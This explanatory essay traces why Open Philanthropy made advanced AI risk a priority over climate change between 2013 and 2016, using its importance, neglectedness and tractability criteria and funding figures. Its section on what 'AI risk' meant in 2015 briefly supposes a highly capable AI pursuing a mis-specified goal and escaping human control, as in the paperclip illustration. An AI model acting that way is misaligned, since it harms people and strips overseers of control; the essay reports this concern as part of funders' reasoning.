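# Why effective altruist funders chose AI risk over climate change in the mid-2010s

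## The funders and how they chose causes

Between 2013 and 2016 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the effective altruism movement, studied both climate change and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It made AI a major priority and decided against funding most climate work. Open Philanthropy recommends how to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Choosing AI did not mean closing a large climate programme, because it had none. It used a method for comparing problems, and much of the later argument over its choice is about that method.

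### The organisations and their names

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. The name dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose it while founding a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) describes both an intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with given resources and a practical project of acting on the answer. It provisionally defines "good" as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. A donor who accepts this has no special reason to favour a disease because a relative had it. Evidence can also come from sources other than randomised trials, and MacAskill gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as a question that no trial can answer.

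Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, before the name "effective altruism" existed, to find charities that donors could trust to do a lot of good. In *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, Karnofsky (2012) called GiveWell's approach up to 2011 "passive", meaning that it looked for the best existing organisations and supported them without conditions.

Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Good Ventures has said it had no full-time staff and relied on outside researchers for recommendations. MacAskill put its potential assets at $14 billion in 2019 and its grants at over $200 million a year.

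GiveWell and Good Ventures ran a joint research project, GiveWell Labs, that looked well beyond GiveWell's usual health charities. In August 2014 they renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the reasoning. The project was then only a brand, and its staff formally worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. For most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The claim that effective altruist funders chose AI therefore mostly means that a small research staff recommended it and one couple's foundation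 funded it.

Other donors mattered too. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10 per cent of their income, for life, to whichever organisations they believe most cost-effective. More than 3,500 people had signed by 2019. Two wealthy individuals funded work on AI risk before Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report of August 2015, names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn also co-founded two organisations with similar concerns, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk, a donor from outside the movement, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. That would have covered the budgets of MIRI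 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each about $1 million a year at the time, for five years.

### Why the cause came before the charity

Open Philanthropy decided early on to start by choosing a cause, rather than by asking which charity is best, as most people who want to give well do. Its May 2012 blog post, *Strategic cause selection*, describes how large foundations usually work: the founder picks a broad area such as education or the environment "from the heart", and only then do the staff consult experts, write a strategy and assess applicants. The post does not object to the later steps. It offers a working guess that most of the difference in how much good philanthropists do comes from the choice of area, which is the step they think about least.

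A year later the idea had become a research plan. GiveWell (2013) defined a "cause" as a set of problems or opportunities where the people involved are likely to deal with one another and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. Malaria and AI risk are both causes in this sense.

The reasons for starting there were partly practical. GiveWell had found that it could not judge a project without knowing the field around it. When it tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, whose work it already knew well, it had to survey the surrounding funders to get even a basic sense of the group's position. In fields it did not know, its opinion of a project changed sharply with each new fact.

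Good projects also may not exist until a funder goes looking for them. A field with no proposals ready to fund might still put plenty of money to use if a funder committed to it for several years, met the people in it and encouraged them to try things. Nearly every major foundation, including some that GiveWell admired, also organised its giving by cause.

GiveWell considered the alternative of backing the programmes with the strongest formal evidence, in any field. In its experience, such programmes are rare and are mostly in global health and nutrition. A funder following that rule would have had little reason to look at climate policy or AI.

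GiveWell's staff surveyed causes, starting with "shallow" investigations of roughly 20 hours each. They asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it. They would then study the most promising causes for about three months. Climate change was one of the first causes they examined, and it took much longer than 20 hours because the literature is so large.

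### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The 2012 post already contained a rough list of what makes a good cause. It asked for a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be. It also asked for a shortage of other people able to close the gap, whether businesses, voters or rival philanthropists. Over the next few years this settled into the criteria that Open Philanthropy still used after it had picked its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016:

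- **Importance:** how much good would follow if a problem were solved or reduced. This depends on how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply.
- **Neglectedness:** how few resources the problem already receives, particularly from other major philanthropists. The opposite is crowdedness.
- **Tractability:** how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Open Philanthropy looked for clear ways in which a funder could contribute to significant progress.

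Open Philanthropy wanted causes that were strong on "some combination" of these and gave no formula for trading one against another. A formula came from 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the movement that advises people on careers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Open Philanthropy with the original framework and then turns each criterion into a ratio. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the ideas match:

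- Importance = good done ÷ per cent of the problem solved
- Tractability = per cent of the problem solved ÷ per cent increase in resources
- Neglectedness = per cent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors together cancels "per cent of the problem solved" and "per cent increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know.

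Suppose, for example, that a disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life worldwide, so solving 1 per cent of the problem would save 10,000 healthy years. Suppose also that doubling the money spent on it would solve 5 per cent of the problem, or 0.05 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in spending. If the world now spends $10 million on it, one more dollar is an increase of 0.00001 per cent. The product is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.005 healthy years per dollar, or one healthy year for every $200.

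If current spending is instead $1 billion and everything else stays the same, an extra dollar is a hundred times smaller as a share of the total, and a healthy year costs $20,000.

That hundredfold gap assumes that doubling the resources produces the same progress in the crowded field as in the empty one. The usual defence is that returns diminish, because people fund the best opportunities first and later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last, although it costs twice as much. Critics dispute how far this holds. 80,000 Hours itself adds that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, a huge problem that gets little direct attention, but which many scientists avoid because they think it is very hard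 to solve.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two extra points mean ten times better. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming. Factory farming is therefore more than a thousand times as neglected, and gets at least six more points for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours also warns that the results depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and anyone with a motive could make a cause look better by defining it narrowly.

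In February 2017, after Open Philanthropy had chosen AI, 80,000 Hours announced its definition of solvability in terms of doubling resources. The formula expresses the logic clearly, but it should not be mistaken for a calculation that Open Philanthropy's staff made in 2015.

### Expected value

In the disease example, the results of spending were certain, which they almost never are in practice. The standard way to account for uncertainty is to calculate the expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products.

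Suppose one grant will certainly save 100 lives, while another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 20,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of the first is 100 lives, and that of the second is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives. A funder who chooses by expected value picks the second, knowing that it will very probably save nobody.

80,000 Hours scores tractability the same way, giving a 10 per cent chance of solving an entire problem the same score as a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction. It acknowledges that risk-averse people may not value the two equally.

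### Catastrophes and the long future

Both climate change and AI came to Open Philanthropy's attention partly as global catastrophic risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term for risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. Its examples include asteroid strikes, extreme climate change and "intelligent machines". In an early blog post, Open Philanthropy wrote that climate change might cause a major humanitarian crisis, for instance through unprecedented numbers of refugees. It grouped AI with nuclear and biological weapons as technologies that could make wars, terrorist acts and accidents more dangerous.

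Existential risks are a narrower class, covering only events that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt civilisation over several centuries, because humanity would have recovered its prospects. The same war would be existential if the survivors never recovered.

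The 2014 document reproduces an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit about how much this distinction matters. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent nearly all of the history that humans might have had.

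This line of thought leads to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The 2014 document does not use the word, and in it Open Philanthropy listed the moral weight of the far future among its open questions. Its notes acknowledge that some people see nothing bad in preventing future people from coming into existence. Open Philanthropy also argued that governments and companies may lack the incentive to deal with unlikely disasters that would harm everybody, which is a reason to work on catastrophes whatever one thinks about the far future.

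A longtermist view makes a large difference to a cause's importance score. 80,000 Hours, which takes this view, judges the scale of a problem by how much it matters for future generations. By that measure, a small change in the risk of extinction can count for as much as curing a major disease.

### What "AI risk" meant in 2015

These funders used "AI risk" to mean the risk from systems much more powerful than any that existed at the time. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) says that systems able to match humans at a wide range of mental tasks might plausibly arrive this century. They could bring enormous benefits but also do great harm through deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents.

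Misuse is the easier risk to understand. A government might use AI to control its population by sifting through huge amounts of surveillance data, or to run cyberattacks. The 2015 report on AI also considers a country whose AI could manage much of its military strategy. A rival that expected this might feel threatened enough to destabilize nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers.

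The worry about accidents was that someone would build a very capable system, give it a slightly wrong goal, and lose control of it. In the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips. Though nobody expected that exact scenario, it illustrates how a system could pursue a harmless-sounding goal so effectively that it takes resources people need to live.

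Even if the system understood what its makers had wanted, it would act, without malice, on the goal they actually gave it. Open Philanthropy compared the situation with that of other species, whose welfare often depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent, and which suffer mostly because humans want the same land and resources.

Open Philanthropy called many aspects of these risks highly uncertain, including when such systems might arrive. It said that losing control in this way seemed to require an AI with very broad abilities that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. It added that narrower systems, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world first. In 2015 it also mentioned two separate concerns, unemployment caused by AI and the moral standing of AI systems, but it had not examined them closely.

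## What moved between 2013 and 2016, and what did not

A funder can shift towards a cause by ranking it higher among its priorities, spending more staff time on it, or giving it more money. People in the wider movement can also come to think better of the cause, whatever the funder does. At Open Philanthropy these changes did not all happen together. Whether Open Philanthropy shifted towards climate change also depends on whether one counts solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it). Open Philanthropy treated it as a separate cause from the rest of climate change almost from the start.

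### Two reviews in 2013

Open Philanthropy's *Anthropogenic Climate Change*, published on 10 May 2013, concluded that unmitigated warming would do enormous harm through hunger, flooding, ill health and economic damage. The staff reached this conclusion after reading the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

They then listed what a philanthropist could fund: cleaner technology, geoengineering research, adaptation (such as research on drought-resistant crops) and campaigns for policies such as a carbon tax. They were not confident about the likely returns to any of these. They found that governments, businesses and foundations were already spending heavily on climate change, but that relatively little of the money went to geoengineering research.

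So GiveWell looked harder at geoengineering. GiveWell (2013) published a first write-up in July and updated it in October, and its staff spoke to a range of experts and went to a conference on the subject. GiveWell's *Geoengineering research* (2013), a blog post of 16 October, called it the most promising part of climate philanthropy the staff had come across. They concentrated on solar geoengineering rather than on removing carbon dioxide because it looked faster and cheaper, though riskier, and had less funding. They found only about $11 million a year going to it worldwide, which they thought was probably an underestimate.

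The case for funding solar geoengineering research rested on the possibility that warming would turn out far worse than scientists projected. Geoengineering might then halt or reverse it fairly quickly, and governments would want to know how to do it, or why they should not.

The staff also had serious reservations. Some of the experts were ambivalent about a new funder, because more attention might make a dangerous intervention more likely or weaken the case for cutting emissions. The staff were "extremely wary" of any field where well-informed people felt that way. The benefits also depended on a long chain of conditions. The research would have to remain useful decades later, when scientists with better tools might have overtaken it, and it would have to matter to decision-makers. Few organisations were ready to take the money, so a funder would have to build the field by arranging meetings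 and persuading people to enter it.

In October 2013 they paused the investigation. Their rule was to stop when learning much more would take far more effort than they had already spent, and here it could have taken months or years. They kept geoengineering on the list and thought the next step was probably to find a full-time specialist. In the meantime, they tried working with a consultant.

### The shortlist of June 2014

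Eight months later, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) named three risk areas the staff might work on: biosecurity, geoengineering research and governance, and AI. Alexander Berger, a member of the research staff, listed them in the order he would have chosen them that day. Biosecurity covers pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and research that somebody could misuse to cause great harm.

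He reached the list in two steps. First he set aside most natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have existed for several hundred thousand years, and if they had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 4 per cent. Natural risks on that scale are therefore unlikely. The argument does not cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which are too new to have a track record. (Berger acknowledged that reasoning from our own survival can mislead, since nobody would be here to reason if humanity had died out, but what he knew about individual risks pointed the same way.)

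He then considered who else was funding each risk. As far as he knew, climate change and nuclear security were the only global catastrophic risks that attracted large philanthropic sums. This counted against both, though he made an exception for geoengineering. He gave less weight to government funding, and biosecurity stayed at the top of the list despite receiving about $5 billion from the US government in 2012. Berger defended this on the grounds that governments and foundations have different incentives, and that a foundation might influence how a government spends its much larger budget.

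He thought that over the next 50 to 100 years, the three remaining causes carried perhaps a 1 per cent chance or more of harm extreme enough to alter the course of civilisation. He stressed that this was very difficult to quantify.

In June 2014, a climate cause ranked above AI on Berger's list. His reasons were that solar geoengineering might be a cheap, fast response to unexpectedly severe warming, and that it might be cheap enough for a small country to try alone, which could start a conflict. He did not want to promote its use, but he thought better information might make its use more or less likely, and that either result could do great good.

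He was much less sure about AI. The investigation was at an earlier stage, and he was not confident that AI belonged above other candidates he had left off the list. Most academic AI researchers seemed unworried about the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified their lack of concern, and he thought such an assessment might be worth supporting even if it confirmed their view. He guessed that Open Philanthropy would spend less on AI than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

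Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He accepted that expert opinion was a reason to doubt that much useful preparation could be done yet, but he thought the stakes justified the work even if it had a fairly low chance of mattering. He already hoped to make AI a priority. His view mattered because he and Cari Tuna oversaw the choice of causes, and by 2016 the ranking of causes was much closer to his.

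In late 2014, geoengineering still ranked above AI and received more staff time. According to Open Philanthropy, Howie Lempel, who handled most of this work, was mainly responsible for detailed investigations of biosecurity and geoengineering, and gave AI a lighter look alongside several other causes.

### The priorities of March 2015

By the following March the staff were ready to move from studying causes to making grants and hiring people. Open Philanthropy (2015) made biosecurity its top priority and listed geoengineering and AI among several second priorities. A spreadsheet that went with this update set out the reasoning for fourteen causes. Five of them are enough to show where climate change stood:

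| Cause | Priority (1 is highest) | Risk level | Opportunities for a philanthropist | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Hire a specialist |
| Geoengineering research and governance | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Make one or more grants to build up the field, preferably major |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Monitor; unsure how crowded it is |
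| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many suitable | Monitor for outstanding opportunities |
| Climate change other than geoengineering | 4 | Medium-high | Not many suitable | Not prioritized |

The staff ranked climate change at priority 4, two places below geoengineering, even though both have the same risk level. They thought a philanthropist could still find something useful to fund in geoengineering, but doubted it for the rest of climate change, where the obvious projects already had generous funding.

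The staff rated the risk from AI higher, but they were only watching the field and did not yet know what Elon Musk's recent donation would leave for others to fund. They already wanted to make a grant for geoengineering, so someone who saw only this table would have expected the next large sum to go there.

The staff set the priorities by informal judgement rather than by formula. Nuclear weapons and climate change have the same entries for risk and opportunities but different ranks, which would be odd if the staff had simply added up scores.

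### How AI moved ahead

The two second priorities each received a grant that summer. In July 2015 Good Ventures gave $500,000 to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, which brings scientists and policymakers from developing countries into discussions about how to govern solar geoengineering. The initiative takes no position on whether to use the technology. In August Good Ventures gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI risk, according to its *Grants Database*.

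AI moved ahead over the same months. According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), dated 17 September, the staff had spent much time on the Future of Life Institute grant and had raised the priority of AI since making it. Their top priorities in global catastrophic risks for the next six months were to investigate AI further and to find a full-time biosecurity specialist. In March they had seen little need for an AI specialist, but interest in the field had grown quickly, and they were now working with a contractor who might become one.

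Geoengineering was missing from those top priorities, and the update gives no reason. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it had made the July grant while geoengineering ranked relatively high, and that it had since chosen to focus mainly on biosecurity and AI. GiveWell's *Governance of solar radiation management* (2015), published in October, still found little private philanthropy in the area, so the staff had not come to see the field as crowded.

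Geoengineering is the clearest case of a climate cause losing its place to AI. It was as high a priority as AI in March 2015 but outside the main focus six months later. Most likely, the small staff could pursue only a few causes seriously and had come to prefer AI.

On 29 April 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI would be a major priority for the year. Biosecurity would also get a full-time specialist and at least $10 million in grants. Open Philanthropy did not plan to prioritise any other global catastrophic risk, though it might make occasional grants. A week later, Karnofsky (2016) repeated the announcement in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A further post gave the reasons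 for the decision.

### Where the staff's time went

In 2016, Open Philanthropy committed mainly staff time to AI. It described AI as a larger bet than its other focus areas because of the senior staff time involved, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky set a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but he set none for AI and was not sure that Open Philanthropy would find much to fund.

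Daniel Dewey, the former contractor, would work on AI full-time. Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, would each give it significant time, and others would help. At the start of 2015 only six people had spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy, and the team had roughly doubled since then. For an organisation of that size, this was a lot of staff time, much of it from senior people.

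Karnofsky acknowledged that because he and Beckstead were generalists, their work on AI would leave less time for choosing new causes, improving estimates of cost-effectiveness and publishing research. Open Philanthropy set no target for its scientific research programme in 2016, partly because the senior generalists were busy with AI. Work on AI had already taken time from biosecurity. In September 2015 the staff admitted that they could have spent less time on the Future of Life Institute grant and more on finding a biosecurity specialist.

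Geoengineering must have lost some attention too, since it had been one of Lempel's two main subjects in 2014. But the staff had looked at emissions, clean technology and adaptation in 2013 and gone no further, so those subjects had almost no staff time to lose.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy continued to make grants for solar geoengineering after the field lost its priority. In May 2016, the month it published its case for prioritizing AI risk, it gave $76,234 to a group at American University for a meeting of academics on how to govern solar geoengineering. Open Philanthropy's *American University — Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment* (2016) calls the topic "an area of interest" but not a primary focus.

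Larger sums followed in 2017. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* lists $776,095 in March for work at the University of California, Los Angeles, on governance. In September, the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative received another $2 million over three years. According to Good Ventures' *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support*, part of this was for a new fund to support modeling of how solar geoengineering would affect developing countries.

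These four grants, from July 2015 to September 2017, total about $3.35 million. Open Philanthropy (2017) also gave a grant to Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, alongside Bill Gates, the Hewlett Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

AI received more money than solar geoengineering, and received it sooner. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 news article, reported several recent AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's funder, including one for $5.5 million. That grant and the Future of Life Institute grant total about $6.7 million. These two AI grants, both made by September 2016, were worth twice as much as the four solar geoengineering grants made by the end of 2017, and the other AI grants widen the gap.

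Funding for solar geoengineering rose even as its priority fell. It received $500,000 in 2015, when it started the year's grantmaking as a joint second priority, and at least $2.8 million in 2017, when it was outside the main focus. This can happen because a priority can change at a single meeting, while a small field can take a few years to produce good applicants. In 2013 the staff had found hardly anyone ready to take a grant. Support continued into the next decade. Good Ventures lists a $7 million grant in October 2021 to the same organisation, by then called the Degrees Initiative, and Open Philanthropy still considered the governance of solar geoengineering largely neglected.

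None of this money was for cutting emissions. Some of the staff's worries about geoengineering came from people who feared it would distract from cutting emissions. Anyone who thinks of climate philanthropy as carbon taxes and solar panels would reasonably say that Open Philanthropy hardly funded climate work in these years.

### Climate advice elsewhere in the movement

Other effective altruists were free to choose differently from Open Philanthropy, and at least one prominent organisation was still advising climate donors in 2016. Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation, had investigated 50 climate charities in 2013. Of those that cut emissions directly, it judged Cool Earth the most cost-effective. Cool Earth helps rainforest communities earn a living so that they gain more from keeping their land than from selling it to loggers.

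Giving What We Can still recommended Cool Earth early in 2016. At that time, Hillebrandt, Snowden and colleagues gave climate change five out of five for impact, one for neglectedness and two for tractability in *Climate Change Cause Area Report*. They estimated that Cool Earth prevented a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for every $1.34 it received. Assuming that every 5,000 tonnes emitted led to the loss of one year of healthy life, they calculated that saving such a year through Cool Earth would cost about $6,700, but warned that this figure was extremely uncertain.

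The recommendation was for people who had already decided to give to climate change. For everyone else, Hillebrandt and colleagues expected donations to do the most good in global health, where proven treatments could prevent many of the deaths that warming would cause, for less money than cutting emissions.

Climate change also ranked below another cause here, but that cause was global health, so a donor could have followed this advice and passed over climate change without any opinion about AI. Members of Giving What We Can may not have agreed with the advice or followed it. But the advice does show that climate change was still among the movement's recommendations when Open Philanthropy turned to AI.

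### Whether global poverty lost more

Global poverty started with more support from these funders than climate change did, so it had more to lose. GiveWell had built its reputation on health charities in poor countries, and Good Ventures supported that work. Of twenty consecutive grants in Good Ventures' database from June to December 2015, five were for global health and development. They totaled about $2.1 million, more than half of which went to GiveWell itself. The twenty also include the one AI grant and the one solar geoengineering grant, but nothing for other work on climate change.

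AI's rise did not obviously reduce any of this, but global health missed a chance to expand in 2016. In his plans for that year, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy still lacked the staff to pick its own focus areas in global health and development, beyond its connection to GiveWell and its support for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. It did not intend to hire them that year. As the organisation roughly doubled in size, its new specialists worked on criminal justice, farm animals, AI and biosecurity. Global health's share of staff attention therefore very probably fell, even if its funding did not.

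Global poverty probably lost more of its share of the organisation than climate change did, leaving geoengineering aside. But the organisation was growing, so the loss was mild, and AI accounted for only part of it.

### Is "shift" the right word?

In late 2014, someone who worked mainly on other things was doing a light investigation of AI, and by May 2016 AI had the largest claim on Open Philanthropy's senior staff time.

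The phrase "a shift from climate change to AI" is harder to defend, mainly because of the order of events. Open Philanthropy found in 2013 that most climate work was well funded, and it marked that work "not prioritized" in March 2015, when it was still only monitoring AI. AI therefore cannot have displaced it. The phrase fits solar geoengineering better, because geoengineering lost rank and staff time as AI gained them, although its grants grew.

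Funding AI doesn't seem to have diverted money from most climate work. The money could have gone there, but the staff's own ranking suggests that if AI had dropped off the list in 2015, biosecurity and solar geoengineering would have been next in line for the money and time. Most climate work was two places further down because the staff thought other people were already paying for it.

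## Neglectedness and the money already in climate change

That other people were already paying for climate work matters to a donor only if money achieves less in a field that has plenty of it. Put into steps, the argument for AI risk goes roughly like this:

1. As money enters a field, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
2. Climate change already had large funders.
3. AI risk had almost none.
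4. So an extra dollar would do more good if it went to AI risk.

The first three steps favor AI risk, but they don't establish the conclusion on their own. A dollar might still do more good if spent on climate change, if that problem were much more important or much easier to make progress on. How strongly the steps favor AI risk depends on numbers that were fairly uncertain at the time.

### What climate change already received

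In its 2013 review, Open Philanthropy put American philanthropic spending on climate change at a few hundred million dollars a year. The staff had found three differing estimates. By the first, US foundations gave about $900 million in 2008, but that year included a one-off transfer from the Hewlett Foundation to ClimateWorks, another climate funder. By the second, foundations gave about $330 million to climate and energy in 2009. By the third, environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy that year, while the conservative groups and industry associations that opposed them spent $259 million. The staff said they did not have a good sense of how these figures were calculated.

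The US government spent far more, about $8 billion a year ($8.3 billion in the 2012 fiscal year). Roughly $6 billion of this went to developing technology to reduce emissions. The staff found no estimate of worldwide spending.

The funders knew less about what the money in climate change bought than about how much there was. They had the impression that most philanthropists were trying to persuade governments to adopt climate policies, while governments and private investors paid for technology. They did not know how much philanthropy went to adaptation. They had shown that the field was large, but they left open whether existing funders had missed any unusually good opportunities.

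### Why solar geoengineering passed the test

Solar geoengineering was the exception because it received very little funding and might prove crucial if warming turned out far worse than expected. The staff had read about it in the press, and a panel of economists had recommended research on it.

GiveWell added up the funding for every solar geoengineering project it could find and got a total of about $11 million a year worldwide. It began with a list that two researchers had compiled, searched for more projects, and asked an online group of specialists what was missing. The total left out work that universities paid for from their general budgets, and it counted three projects as zero because their funding was unknown. It also overcounted some grants, because staff included the full amount even when only part of it was for solar geoengineering.

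Other evidence suggested that the field was very small. In fiscal years 2009 and 2010, US agencies spent $949,000 on solar geoengineering research and $83.5 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air. GiveWell's staff knew of only one dedicated philanthropic fund, Bill Gates's, which had given out $4.6 million since 2007. GiveWell found the lack of funding "striking" compared with the other causes it had looked at.

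Solar geoengineering passed partly because the staff looked at it separately. The $11 million is close to nothing as a share of US climate philanthropy and federal climate spending, so someone who treated climate change as a single cause would have missed it. The staff had no figure for adaptation, so they couldn't tell whether it would have passed too. 80,000 Hours warned about narrow definitions, but a broad definition can also mislead, by hiding a neglected problem inside a crowded one.

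### What AI risk received

The best count of early spending on AI risk appeared after the decision, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It covers organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI much more capable than people:

| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |

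In 2014 nearly all work on AI risk took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme on it.

The count leaves out mainstream computer science research on verifying and controlling software because its relevance was hard to judge, though some of it might have turned out to be useful. The federal climate figure is much broader. Counting both fields by the same rule would narrow the gap but seems very unlikely to close it.

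When Open Philanthropy announced its AI priority in May 2016, it called the cause "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists". Musk, the one very large private donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Government funders were interested but seemed heavily constrained. AI research as a whole was a big field with plenty of corporate money, but few of its leading researchers worked on the risks. Open Philanthropy's staff also considered neglectedness when comparing problems within AI, and were less inclined to work on job losses from automation partly because that subject was somewhat less neglected.

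AI risk was becoming less neglected as it rose up Open Philanthropy's list, with spending on it nearly quadrupling between 2014 and 2016. If neglectedness had determined the ranking, AI should have slipped a little. Neglectedness also explains little about why AI moved ahead of solar geoengineering, since both fields were tiny. It accounts fairly well for most climate work staying near the bottom of the list, but AI's rise must have had other causes.

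### What logarithmic returns imply

To put a size on the head start, one needs a rule for how quickly returns diminish. If S is a field's yearly spending, the logarithmic rule that 80,000 Hours favours is:

total good = k × ln(S)

good from one extra dollar = k ÷ S

Here k is how much good a given percentage increase in spending does, which combines importance and tractability. If k is the same for two fields, the good an extra dollar does in each is inversely proportional to the field's current spending.

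Take $3 million as a round figure for AI risk, close to the estimate for 2015. The head start then depends on what one compares it with:

| Compared with | Yearly spending | How many times more good an extra dollar does for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering, worldwide | $11 million | about 4 |
| Climate philanthropy, US | $300 million | 100 |
| Climate spending, US government | $8.3 billion | about 2,800 |

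These ratios are for a single dollar, but each further dollar of a large gift to a small field does noticeably less good. If a funder gives $10 million, the gain is k × ln(13 ÷ 3), or about 1.47k, for AI risk and k × ln(310 ÷ 300), or about 0.033k, for climate philanthropy. The gift does about 45 times as much good in AI risk, which is still a large advantage but less than half that of the first dollar.

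The argument depends mostly on the assumption that k is the same in both fields, which is stronger than it looks. It implies that doubling the money for climate philanthropy would do no more good than doubling the money for AI risk, even though the first means adding $300 million and the second means adding $3 million. Anyone who thinks that a second $300 million for climate change would do 100 times as much good as a second $3 million for AI risk should be indifferent between the two causes. That view is defensible, since it roughly amounts to thinking that a dollar is about equally useful in both fields.

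The ratio of 100 means that doubling climate money would have to do 100 times as much good as doubling AI risk money for the two causes to be equally good, so the ratio alone is not enough to determine which cause is better.

### Whose money to count

Whether the head start is 100 or 2,800 depends entirely on whose money one counts, and the larger one would be much harder to overcome.

The argument for counting government money is that a better solar panel is just as useful whoever paid for it, so a donor who funds solar research is adding to billions of dollars of public and private investment. The argument against is that governments and philanthropists mostly buy different things. Federal spending on battery research does not make a campaign for a carbon tax more crowded. For a donor to that campaign, the relevant total is what other campaigners spend, which in 2009 was a few hundred million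 dollars. It is less clear how to treat the $259 million that opponents spent, which makes the campaign harder to win but also means that campaigners have less of an advantage than their own spending suggests.

The sensible approach is to choose the figure that fits the activity, which means that no single number describes climate change as a whole.

Open Philanthropy seems to have leaned towards counting philanthropic money. If it had counted all of the US government's roughly $5 billion for biosecurity, the logarithmic rule would have made an extra dollar for AI risk worth about 1,700 times as much as one for biosecurity, on neglectedness alone. Open Philanthropy would then have been very unlikely to make biosecurity its top priority, as it did in March 2015. The ratio of 100 therefore probably reflects how the staff saw climate change better than 2,800 does.

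### Neglected corners and public money

The most developed case against dismissing climate change as crowded came several years after the decision, from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and runs a climate fund. In *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) accept that returns diminish and that the surge of money into climate philanthropy has probably made the average opportunity less valuable than it was a few years earlier, but they argue that a careful donor does not have to fund the average opportunity.

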